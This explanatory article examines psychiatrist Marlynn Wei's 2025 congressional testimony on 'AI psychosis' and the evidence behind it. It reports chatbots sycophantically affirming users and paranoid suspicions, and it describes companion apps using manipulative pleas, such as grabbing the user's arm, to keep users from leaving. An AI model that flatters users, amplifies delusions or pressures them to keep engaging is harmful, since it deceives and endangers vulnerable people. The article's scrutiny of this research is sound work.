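# Marlynn Wei on "AI psychosis" and the mental-health risks of chatbot companions

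## Who Marlynn Wei is and how Wei came to testify on chatbots

Marlynn Wei is a psychiatrist and psychotherapist in New York City who also holds a law degree and writes about artificial intelligence and mental health. Wei focuses mainly on how chatbots, programs that converse in human-sounding text or speech, affect people who turn to them for comfort, advice or company. In 2025 "AI psychosis" became a popular informal label, not a diagnosis, for cases in which someone loses touch with reality during heavy chatbot use. Wei published a column called "The Emerging Problem of 'AI Psychosis'" on 21 July 2025 and testified about chatbots before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 18 November. The 14-page written statement, *Testimony of Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D.*, has 45 footnotes and draws on randomised trials, tests with scripted prompts, surveys and cases from the press, which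 vary in strength as evidence.

### Career and earlier writing

Wei graduated from Yale Law School and Yale School of Medicine, then trained in psychiatry in the Harvard residency at Massachusetts General Hospital and McLean Hospital, according to *Marlynn Wei*, a contributor profile in UX Magazine, which covers digital product design. Wei's New York practice offers psychodynamic and integrative therapy to adults and professionals. Psychodynamic therapy works on the patterns that patients repeat in relationships, including with the therapist, which fits Wei's attention to how people become attached to chatbots.

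Wei's clinical background has limits as evidence. Wei specialises in adults, so the testimony's pages on children and teenagers rest on other people's surveys and tests. The testimony contains no original research, and Wei came to Congress as a clinician who interprets the studies of others. The footnotes cite five of Wei's own 2025 columns for Psychology Today, a magazine for general readers: "Can AI Be Your Therapist?" from May, the July column, and pieces from September and October on hidden dangers, emotional manipulation and "blindspots".

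Wei also writes a free newsletter, listed in the directory Reletter as *AI & Mental Health*. The directory describes it as weekly but shows 49 issues over three years, or about one every three weeks. One recent issue, on "epistemic resilience", starts from a study in which people with access to AI answers became less willing to admit that they did not know something. Another, "The 'Good Enough' AI", takes its title from the psychoanalyst D. W. Winnicott, who wrote in 1953 that children need an attentive parent, not a perfect one.

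Wei's interest in the subject predates the alarm of 2025 and began with possible benefits. In *Can Human-AI Collaboration Enhance Empathy?*, a 2023 piece in UX Magazine, Wei described a system called HAILEY that Sharma and colleagues (2022) had tested with members of TalkLife, an online peer-support forum. When a member drafted a reply, HAILEY suggested more empathic wording, which the member could accept, reword or reject. By Wei's account, about 70% of participants felt more confident in giving support afterwards, and the gain was largest among those who found empathy difficult. However, 37 of the 139 people with access to the system ignored it. Wei also pointed out two gaps in the trial, which excluded posts about crises and did not ask recipients to rate the messages for empathy. Wei concluded that in work requiring human judgement, such as mental health care, AI should augment people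 and not replace them.

Wei remained both interested and cautious in 2024. *ChatGPT Outperforms Humans in Emotional Awareness Test* describes an experiment in which researchers gave ChatGPT 20 imagined situations and asked what the people in them would feel. ChatGPT scored higher than people generally do. Wei called the result promising but pointed out that the researchers had not tested whether ChatGPT could turn this awareness into an empathetic response. Wei added that "artificial intimacy", a closeness that grows out of reliance on artificial empathy, could leave people more alienated and lonelier. Wei used the same phrase in the testimony.

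Another 2024 piece, *6 Ways to Improve Psychological AI Apps and Chatbots*, fits less easily with what Wei later told Congress. It suggests ways to keep people using mental health apps, citing a study in which only 5 to 19% were still using them after one week. Wei's suggestions include easier set-up, less repetition, personal feedback and reliable reminders, and Wei notes that new content and a supportive, positive tone keep users coming back. In the 2025 testimony, Wei mentions the same early drop-off but says it gives companies a reason to make chatbots "sticky", a design that can undermine the benefits.

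The two positions are partly compatible. A programme for cutting down on drinking cannot help someone who has deleted it, whereas a companion app may profit from a user who would do better to log off. But both products use a warm tone and a steady supply of novelty to keep people engaged, and Wei does not say in either text how much engagement is too much.

Wei, a psychiatrist, created the theatre performance *Elixir: Digital Immortality* under the name Mar Hwa Wei. It is about an AI start-up that offers its customers digital immortality. An arts organisation presented an online version in June 2020, for one audience member at a time, according to MAX's *Elixir* (2020). The biography in MAX's *ELIXIR*, a longer page on the same production, lists mortality, loss and memorialisation among the themes of Wei's work. Wei devotes one sentence of the testimony to the real technology, writing that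 AI characters can mimic fictional or historical individuals, religious figures and real people, living or dead. Other writers call imitations of the dead "griefbots" and copies of living people "digital twins". Wei uses neither term in the testimony and does not distinguish the risks of these imitations from those of other companions.

### The hearing of 18 November 2025

The House Energy and Commerce Committee announced the hearing, titled "Innovation with Integrity: Examining the Risks and Benefits of AI Chatbots", in *Hearing on "Innovation with Integrity"* (2025). The committee's Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations held the hearing and took the testimony under oath.

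The majority's staff gave the reasons for the hearing four days earlier in a memo, *Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations Hearing on November 18, 2025* (2025). The staff wrote that chatbot use had grown quickly, with nearly 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, and that it posed risks to mental health, child safety and privacy. The memo cited a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after conversations with ChatGPT that may have worsened his paranoia, and a 76-year-old man who was fatally injured on his way to meet a "young, beautiful woman" who was in fact a chatbot. It also cited lawsuits that families had filed against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicides of two teenagers and the attempted suicide of a third.

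Members of both parties discussed these cases in their opening statements, which appear in Rev's transcript, *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*. The chairman, Representative Joyce, a physician, asked for a balanced conversation about benefits and harms. Representative Clarke, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, used the term "AI psychosis" and called for far more safety data. Guthrie, who chairs the full committee, argued that chatbots could also help people who now go without care to get it.

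The staff gave no reasons for their choice of witnesses, but they clearly knew Wei's writing. In their memo, they credit Wei with a list of four areas of psychological risk from a September 2025 Psychology Today column. They cite the column again, alongside the Wall Street Journal, as a source on the murder-suicide.

Two other witnesses testified with Wei. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and teaches at Harvard Medical School, asked Congress to fund neutral research and to help AI companies share data with regulators and scientists. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, spoke about what companies do with the intimate details people type into chatbots. Wei classified the products and their psychological risks.

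### Three kinds of chatbot

Wei divides chatbots by the purpose for which their developers built them.

- **General-purpose chatbots**, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle a broad range of tasks. They run on large language models, systems that learn from vast amounts of text to produce replies of their own. Many people also use them for emotional support. Wei credits them with cheap and immediate information about mental health, a nonjudgmental place to reflect, coping strategies and referrals to care.
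- **AI companions** simulate friendship, affection or romance, and companies market them as friends, partners or characters. People use them for entertainment and to relieve loneliness, among other reasons.
- **AI therapy chatbots** deliver mental health support, coaching or psychotherapy. Older ones followed a script, while newer ones use language models to compose each answer, which makes them more flexible and harder to predict. Wei notes that researchers have put only a few through clinical tests.

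Wei leaves out chatbots that help make diagnoses, because the testimony concerns conversation and support. The staff memo has much the same categories, with "entertainment chatbots" in place of companions. According to the memo, the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder.

The division matters because a test result for one kind of product does not apply to another. A trial of a therapy chatbot that clinicians trained and monitored reveals little about a romantic companion. But users do not keep to these categories. In the spoken statement, Wei described a woman in her early twenties who said that ChatGPT understood her better than her friends did, and who then spent hours talking to it over the next few weeks. She was using a general-purpose chatbot as a companion. Wei acknowledges in the testimony's summary that immersive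 use of a general-purpose chatbot, in which the user treats it as a person, raises the same risks as a companion.

### How many people use chatbots for mental health

Wei opened the spoken statement with an estimate that 25 to 50% of people now turn to AI chatbots for mental health support. In the written testimony, Wei attributes the range to two 2025 surveys, one by Rousmaniere and colleagues and one by Stade and colleagues. Wei does not specify whether "people" means all adults, chatbot users or people who already have a mental health condition, and surveys of these groups would give different shares.

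The upper end of the range seems too high to describe the general public. The staff memo cites a 2025 Pew Research Center finding that 34% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT for any purpose. Other chatbots add to that number, but it is hard to see how half of all adults could have used language models for their mental health in the same year. The range makes more sense as a share of people who already use chatbots, or of some group among them.

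Wei also cites a 2025 survey that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. According to the footnote, its author, Marc Zao-Sanders, drew on news headlines and on posts and questions from public platforms such as Reddit, rather than conducting a conventional survey. This method captures what people choose to discuss in public, and they are more likely to post about an AI confidant than about a spreadsheet formula.

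In a footnote, Wei reports far lower figures from the companies. Anthropic found that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude directly served emotional or psychological needs. In an OpenAI study of how people use ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and another 0.4% involved role play.

These percentages are compatible with the surveys, because the surveys count people, while Anthropic counts conversations and OpenAI counts messages. Suppose that 100 people each send a chatbot 100 messages in a month, and that 30 of them each use six of theirs to talk about a break-up or a low mood. Then 30% of the people have used the chatbot for emotional support, but only 180 of the 10,000 messages, or 1.8%, were about it. The share can be lower still if a company sorts messages differently, since it might count a question about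 panic attacks as a search for information. Wei similarly says that the company figures may not capture all mental health use.

A small share of use can still involve many people. Torous told the subcommittee that, by OpenAI's own report, more than a million users a week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicide planning. That is roughly one in 800 users, based on the staff's figure of nearly 800 million a week. These averages also don't show how much of the use comes from heavy users, who are the concern with AI psychosis. The 1.9% could come from millions of people who each ask one question about a quarrel, or from a much smaller group who talk to the chatbot for hours every night.

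Estimates of companion use are even less precise. Wei cites a 2025 report by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media, which found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) puts use among adults at about 16%. These figures can't be used to compare teenagers with adults, because trying a product once is different from using it regularly.

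### The groups of risk

In the written testimony, Wei sorts the dangers into three groups. Emotional and relational risks include emotional dependence, worsening loneliness, manipulation and sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Clinical and safety risks include failures in a crisis, invented information, interference with existing treatment and the amplification of delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. Systemic and ethical risks include privacy, bias, stigma, a lack of transparency and how easily users get around safeguards.

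The spoken statement had four groups, with reality testing, the ability to check whether a belief matches the world outside one's own mind, now separate from crisis management. The September column had already used the four-part list. Some items have moved between versions. The staff's summary of the column places the lack of clinical judgement among the systemic risks, while the written testimony places it among the clinical ones. The groups are best read as a way of arranging the material, and a single feature such as sycophancy can cause harm in several of them.

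There is still a practical reason to keep reality testing separate. A person sliding into a delusion may never mention suicide or ask for help, and a safeguard that looks for words about self-harm would miss them. When Clarke asked how to reduce misinformation, Wei answered that a chatbot cannot know what is real and that the problem is embedded in the technology.

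## What Wei means by "AI psychosis" and how agreeable chatbots may feed delusions

In the written testimony, Wei briefly defines AI psychosis as a name for cases reported in the media of people who "experience a break with reality while using AI". This definition places the break and the chatbot use in the same period but leaves open whether one caused the other. Representative Clarke went further at the hearing, describing conversations that "lead to distorted beliefs or even delusions".

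When Representative Balderson asked how common these cases are, Wei said the rates are mostly unknown, although some platforms have released internal data, according to Rev's transcript.

### Cause, amplifier or content

Suppose a man becomes convinced that a chatbot has chosen him to reveal a new theory of physics. The chatbot may have caused his psychosis, meaning he would have stayed well without it. It may instead have worsened an illness that had already begun, with weeks of agreement turning a passing idea into a fixed belief. Or it may have supplied only the content of his delusion, which sixty years ago might have involved messages from the radio. In that case, he would have become just as ill without the chatbot.

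If chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people, every user is at some risk. If they worsen existing illness, the risk is mainly to people who are already ill or close to it. If they only supply the content of delusions, a more sceptical chatbot might change what a person with psychosis believes without making them any less ill.

Wei writes in the testimony that it is uncertain whether chatbots can cause "delusion spirals" or contribute to them in people already at risk, citing *Delusions by Design?*, a 2025 preprint by Hamilton Morrin and colleagues. In the spoken answer to Balderson, Wei again left open whether chatbots cause the breaks or are "fanning the flames of psychosis". Wei does seem to lean towards the view that chatbots worsen psychosis rather than cause it, since the testimony covers the subject under the heading "Amplification of delusions" and describes how chatbots could strengthen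 a false belief, though Wei writes only that they "potentially" do so.

Wei does not discuss the possibility that the chatbot merely supplies the content of a delusion rather than causing it, and cases reported in the press cannot rule this out. Journalists write about the people in them because a chatbot was involved, and no one can observe how the same person would have fared without it.

The name "AI psychosis" suggests more than Wei's definition does, because it sounds like a diagnosis with a known cause, as "drug-induced psychosis" does. It is also too broad, since psychosis can include hallucinations and disorganised thinking, while the episodes Wei describes consist of delusions. But a short popular name helps families and legislators recognise a pattern and ask about it, as Balderson did.

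Other specialists use different terms. Torous told the subcommittee about "psychotic-like reactions", which avoids asserting that these people have a psychotic illness. Wei keeps the popular name "AI psychosis" in quotation marks, but uses "AI-mediated delusional episodes" when describing the cases. This is a reasonable compromise for a public hearing. But "AI psychosis" would work badly for counting cases, because researchers would first have to decide whether it covers a patient with long-standing schizophrenia whose old delusion has recently come to include ChatGPT.

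### What the delusions are about

Wei reports three emerging themes. In grandiose delusions, people believe they have discovered a special truth or power through AI. In religious or spiritual delusions, they attribute godlike powers to the AI. In the third theme, which Wei calls erotomanic, they become best friends or fall in love with AI.

The romantic theme is the least clearly defined. Psychiatrists use "erotomanic" for the false belief that someone, often a stranger or a celebrity, is in love with the patient. Falling in love with a chatbot may be unwise, but it is a feeling, not a false belief. A user who is certain that the chatbot secretly loves her and is sending her signs through other websites comes much closer to a delusion. Without this distinction, the theme could include many ordinary users of romantic companions.

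The list also leaves out paranoia. Beliefs about being watched or plotted against are a common form of delusion, and the man who killed his mother and himself had them, according to Representative Guthrie.

Some proposed rules would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but Wei told Balderson that this might not help people who see a chatbot as godlike. Disclosure corrects the belief that a chatbot is human, which the 76-year-old man in the staff memo apparently held. Someone who worships an AI already knows it is an AI, and may even take the disclosure as confirmation that it is godlike.

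### How the feedback loop would work

Wei's explanation combines chatbots' sycophancy with their inability to check what is real. Wei takes the idea of a loop between the two from *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), a paper by psychiatrists and AI researchers. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The paper uses the term as an analogy and makes no strong claim that a chatbot has beliefs of its own.

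The loop can start with an everyday worry. In an example from the paper, a user notices that colleagues went to lunch without him and asks the chatbot whether they are trying to exclude him. He still has doubts at this point, and adds that he may be overthinking it.

The chatbot then tends to side with him, partly because of how companies train these systems. Human raters score sample replies, and developers adjust the model towards the replies that score well. People like to have their views confirmed, so the model learns to confirm them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too sycophantic. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on short-term user feedback, as the technology news site The Decoder recalls in *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

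Next, the user takes the reply as evidence because it is fluent and confident and seems to come from a knowledgeable outsider. He drops the "maybe" and writes that his colleagues are excluding him. The chatbot composes each answer from the whole conversation so far, which now contains his firmer statement and its earlier agreement. If it expresses doubt and he objects, it may back down, since chatbots tend to overcorrect when users challenge them. Memory features can carry the belief into later conversations.

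The chatbot can't find out what happened at the office, and the user doesn't check either. If the user asked a colleague, they might learn that the lunch was for people on another project, which might end the worry. But a user who has withdrawn from other people has fewer chances to hear this. Dohnány and colleagues call the result an "echo chamber of one". Emotional attachment to the chatbot can make it worse by prolonging the conversations.

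A chatbot's agreement can also feed suspicion of the chatbot itself. Representative Tonko told the hearing about a Washington Post analysis of nearly 50,000 ChatGPT conversations. In one, a wary user asked whether ChatGPT was a psychological operation disguised as a tool. ChatGPT answered yes and described itself as "disguised as a friend, a genius, a ghost, a god". Tonko acknowledged that the reply may have been an outlier, but it still illustrates how a chatbot can affirm a paranoid suspicion.

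Dohnány and colleagues think the loop could operate in anyone but is more dangerous for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence and are more often isolated. They tested the loop in simulation, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot in 300 short conversations that opened with the complaint about lunch. They gave the simulated users five levels or kinds of paranoia and the chatbots six response styles, and ran each pairing ten times. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

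Paranoia spread in both directions. A more paranoid message from the chatbot predicted a more paranoid one from the simulated user (coefficient 0.37), and the user's effect on the chatbot was larger (0.52). Both estimates account for how paranoid each side already was. The simulation shows that two streams of generated text can escalate together when researchers instruct some of the participants to be paranoid, but not that a person would follow the same path, since a real user may get bored, laugh at the reply or call a friend.

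The authors call many aspects of their proposal speculative. They do not know how common the loop is or whether it affects only people already at risk. Two of them, who work in British mental health clinics, report similar dynamics in patients who used chatbots extensively as psychosis or mania was emerging. This fits the idea that chatbots worsen an illness that has already begun better than the idea that they cause one, but the authors give no case details or numbers.

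### What "50% more" means

The evidence is much stronger for the first half of the loop, in which chatbots agree too readily. Wei told Congress that chatbots affirm users 50% more than humans would, even in scenarios that most people consider manipulative or deceptive. The figure comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that *Science* published in revised form in March 2026.

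The researchers gave 11 language models three sets of material and measured how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The first set contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, which they paired with answers from Reddit users and professional columnists. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, and in each case the community had decided that they were. The third contained about 6,500 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents or forging a supervisor's signature.

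On the advice questions, humans endorsed the user's action in 39% of replies that took a clear position, while the models averaged about 87%, more than twice the human rate. The phrase "50% more", which Wei repeated from the preprint's abstract, refers to the gap in percentage points, which is 48. Most readers would take it to mean that the models endorsed the action in about 59% of replies, so for these questions the wording makes the difference sound smaller than it was.

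However, this comparison does not cover the manipulative and deceptive scenarios that Wei mentions. The models endorsed the user in 47% of clear replies to the harmful statements, but the researchers collected no human replies for comparison. For the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, while the human rate was zero because the researchers had selected only posts that the community condemned. Wei's broader point holds, since the models approved of roughly half the conduct in both sets, but these results do not show that models endorse deception 50% more than humans do.

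The rate also varied widely between models. On the harmful statements, it ranged from 22% for a model from the Chinese developer Qwen to 71% for one from DeepSeek. The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the figures apply to the models of that time.

Another reason for caution is that, on the advice questions, Cheng and colleagues left out 57 to 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones because those replies were neutral or endorsed the user only by implication. With those replies included, the models explicitly endorsed the user about 25% of the time on average, and humans about 12%. The models still did so about twice as often, but the gap falls from 48 percentage points to 13, and two of the 11 models were roughly level with humans.

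Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the replies. Torous warned the subcommittee about studies in which one language model grades others, and said that a human should at least check the results. Cheng's team had two trained students label a sample. The students agreed on 84% of the clear replies, and their labels matched the model's well. They agreed on only about half when they also had to separate implied endorsement from neutrality, so the main figures leave those replies out.

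### From agreement to conviction

In the next step of the loop, agreement makes people surer of themselves. The published version of Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

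| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who received agreement with people who received criticism. In the live chat, the difference in belief was about one point on a seven-point scale. Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same source again. That willingness matters because the loop depends on the user coming back.

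The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism lowering people's confidence, and the researchers cannot separate this from the effect of flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition and explain that people often took neutral replies as mild approval.

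One of the experiments with imagined disputes bears on Wei's doubt about notices. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the reply and others that a person had, although an AI had written all of them. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement influenced them just as much. The influence was stronger among those who saw the adviser as objective, which suggests that an "I am an AI" label could even backfire with users who think machines are impartial. These results weaken the assumption that people discount flattery once they know its source, although the experiment did not test Wei's case of a user who thinks the AI is a god.

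These studies of ordinary users in ordinary quarrels make the loop more plausible, but they don't show that it leads to psychosis. They show that a single conversation can change how right people feel about, say, leaving a sibling off a guest list, and the researchers conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to this. But feeling more justified in a family argument is much less than a delusion, and the researchers did not measure whether the added conviction lasted or would have survived a talk with the sibling. They also chose mild, ambiguous conflicts to avoid distressing people, and it would be unethical to run the same experiment on someone who suspects that the neighbours are spying on him.

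### Critics and later evidence

In an exchange in Science, Meng questioned how the researchers had measured and interpreted sycophancy. Meng also warned that less sycophantic chatbots might seem less empathetic and be harder to use, according to quotations on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect a chatbot to play, and that any single comparison is imperfect.

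Both sides have a fair point. A user who asks for help wording a resignation letter wants an editor, who can leave the decision unquestioned without flattering anyone, while a user who asks whether to resign wants an adviser. The difficulty matters less for delusions, because a chatbot should not tell users that they have godlike powers, whatever its role.

Evidence from real use is beginning to appear. The Decoder reports that Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found cases in which the chatbot had undermined users' ability to make their own decisions. Some users had come to treat it as an authority, and they initially rated the problematic conversations positively. Anthropic concluded that reducing sycophancy would not be enough, because the risk arises from the interaction between user and chatbot. This supports the idea of a feedback loop between the two, and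 Wei's emphasis on agreeableness, though well founded, covers only the chatbot's side of it. But conversation logs contain no psychiatric examination, so Anthropic can't be certain whether a user is delusional, joking or writing fiction.

The same article mentions a Danish psychiatrist who reports a dramatic increase in AI-related delusions. Cases would likely rise if chatbots cause psychosis, but also if they only supply its content, because a growing share of people who fall ill for other reasons will have been using a chatbot. Doctors who have read about AI psychosis are also more likely to ask patients about chatbot use, which could increase the number of reported cases.

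To tell these explanations apart, clinicians need to know whether the belief or the chatbot use came first. Dohnány and colleagues propose seven sets of questions for patients, covering how often they use chatbots, whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people doubted, and whether they could live without the chatbot. None of the questions covers which came first. Clinicians could easily add one that does, and old messages and saved conversations could often help them check the answer.

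## Emotional dependence on AI companions and the promise of AI therapy

Sycophancy is one reason people return to chatbots. Chatbots also mirror a user's language and tone, refer to earlier conversations and answer at any hour. Wei told the subcommittee that these behaviors create an illusion of empathy and connection. Wei adds in the written testimony that users may see the chatbot as human-like and become attached to it, especially if they have few people to turn to. Such an attachment is a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond that feels mutual to the user.

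Wei also called AI companionship "a frictionless relationship", according to Rev's transcript. Talking to a chatbot doesn't require the patience needed with a friend, who may be busy, disagree, or want to talk about her own bad day. Wei writes that a chatbot's constant availability and agreeableness do not model healthy boundaries.

The young woman Wei described at the hearing found ChatGPT comforting at first, but after a few weeks she realised it could not offer the depth of human connection. Her story illustrates how attachment can form and fade, but one person's experience can't show how common either is.

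According to Wei, children and teenagers often start with homework and then shift to more personal conversations. Adults may also use chatbots for company without giving that as their reason. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbots. Some of these descriptions may have come from role play, in which a user can call a character her boyfriend without being attached to him.

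An attachment to an AI companion may be hard to end. Friendships often lapse when someone moves away or changes jobs, but Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that AI companions have no such natural endpoints. They quote a user of the companion app Replika who knew it was a program but worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk. They hypothesize that this lack of endpoints causes harm, and leave the hypothesis for others to test.

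### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

Wei writes that AI companions can reduce loneliness at first, but that the benefit often fades and that excessive use can make loneliness worse. The evidence for early relief is strongest because it comes from experiments.

Earlier researchers had mostly interviewed people who already used companion apps, which left out anyone who had found the app useless and deleted it. Julian De Freitas and colleagues tried to test cause and effect directly in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which Wei cites as evidence that companions relieve loneliness over one week. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes the data from a week-long loneliness study in which 314 participants talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day. A week is too short to show whether the relief lasts, and Wei's footnote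 contains no evidence that it declines.

The size of the benefit also depends on what the companion is compared with. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which a companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, people who texted a randomly assigned peer every day became less lonely than those who texted a companion. However, they had briefly met the peer in person first, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

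Wei relies on a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI to describe the effects of heavy use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. This held after the researchers accounted for each person's starting scores.

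But the researchers did not randomise how long people talked. If two participants are equally lonely on the first day and one goes through a break-up in the second week, she may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, even if ChatGPT did not make her lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight average fall in loneliness over the month could be due to the season or the holidays. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, with a maximum of under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

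In the footnote on this trial, Wei writes that voice chat "initially reduced loneliness" and that the advantage shrank with higher use. "Initially" is misleading here, although Fang and colleagues use the word too. They found that voice users did better than text users overall and that the advantage faded among people who talked longer each day, but they did not show that it faded over the weeks.

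The trial also complicates Wei's account of attachment. People who used the expressive voice became less dependent than those who used text. Text users disclosed more about themselves, and the chatbot's text replies contained a similar level of disclosure, which the researchers suggest may explain the greater dependence. The similar levels of disclosure fit Wei's point about mirroring, but the lower dependence among voice users counts against assuming that the most human-sounding product carries the most risk.

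Averages can also hide a small group of very attached users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

The Character.AI survey also can't separate cause from effect, because participants were questioned only once. People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and the gap was wider among those who used the chatbots intensively or disclosed more to them. Yet intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using chatbots for companionship may lower well-being, by getting people into the habit of turning to chatbots instead of other people, or that unhappy people may seek more companionship from chatbots.

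Wei cites this survey as showing that the link between using chatbots for companionship and lower well-being is stronger for people with fewer human supports. The revised version of the paper does not support this. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but the link with well-being was about the same regardless of network size.

The later study *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about a year. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. But the initial heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who did had lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with other people in person. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose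 from 173 to 217, which fits Wei's account of a gradual shift.

This is the best evidence so far that companions may displace human contact, but it doesn't show whether chatbot use or the loss of contact comes first. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being, so someone who lost touch with friends during the year might have turned to a chatbot afterwards. The effect through continued use was also small. Using chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at the start was associated, through this route, with later well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower. In addition, 63% of the original participants did not return for the second survey. Those who returned had initially been less happy and used chatbots less intensively. The researchers adjusted for this but could not rule out other differences.

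The effect may also vary from person to person. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, concluded that the systems intensified whatever emotional state a user was already in, for better or worse. Interviews can't establish this, but it would help explain why the average effects across all users are so small.

Wei says in one passage of the testimony that overuse "is linked to" worse loneliness, which the studies support. In another, Wei says that excessive use "can worsen" loneliness, which is plausible but more than the studies show. Wei was more careful at the hearing. Asked whether chatbots might lead people to withdraw from human relationships, Wei said that this can happen but that no one is sure how often.

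### When users say goodbye

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye with a plea to stay. Wei told the subcommittee that five out of six companions use manipulative tactics when users say goodbye. The figure comes from a 2025 paper by De Freitas and colleagues, who sent 200 farewells to each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four rounds of messages with the companion before each goodbye. Two of the researchers then judged whether the reply was manipulative.

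They put 59% of PolyBuzz's replies in this category, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The sixth app, Flourish, had none. It is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", although no human users took part in these conversations.

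Some of the replies are milder than "manipulative" implies. About a third suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a party host might. Others are harder to excuse, such as one in which a character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." The test can't show whether companies designed these replies or the models picked them up from human dialogue and fiction. Either way, companies that make money from advertising and subscriptions have little reason to remove them.

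Many users never see such a reply because they leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye only 12 to 23% of the time. But that share could rise above half in long conversations, so the heaviest users are probably the most exposed to these replies.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

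| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Says that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Says that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Presses the user for an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Says that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

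Wei writes in a footnote that the tactics boosted engagement by 14 times. That figure seems to be the increase in messages after the most effective reply, and it is so large partly because people who got a polite goodbye wrote almost nothing. Time spent rose about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half.

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity kept them talking when the companion hinted that it had more to say, and anger prompted some of the extra messages after the other replies. Three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. This supports Wei's description of the tactics as a dark pattern, a design feature that steers users against their own interest. But a slightly longer conversation falls far short of emotional dependence. The tactics may even drive users away, since people in a final experiment were more inclined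 to quit an app that used such tactics.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

Wei is more hopeful about chatbots designed for therapy. The main example is Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth that mostly delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Experts developed its training data, and staff monitored the conversations for safety. By Wei's account, people with access to Therabot had a 51% reduction in depression and a 31% reduction in anxiety after eight weeks, compared with a waiting-list group.

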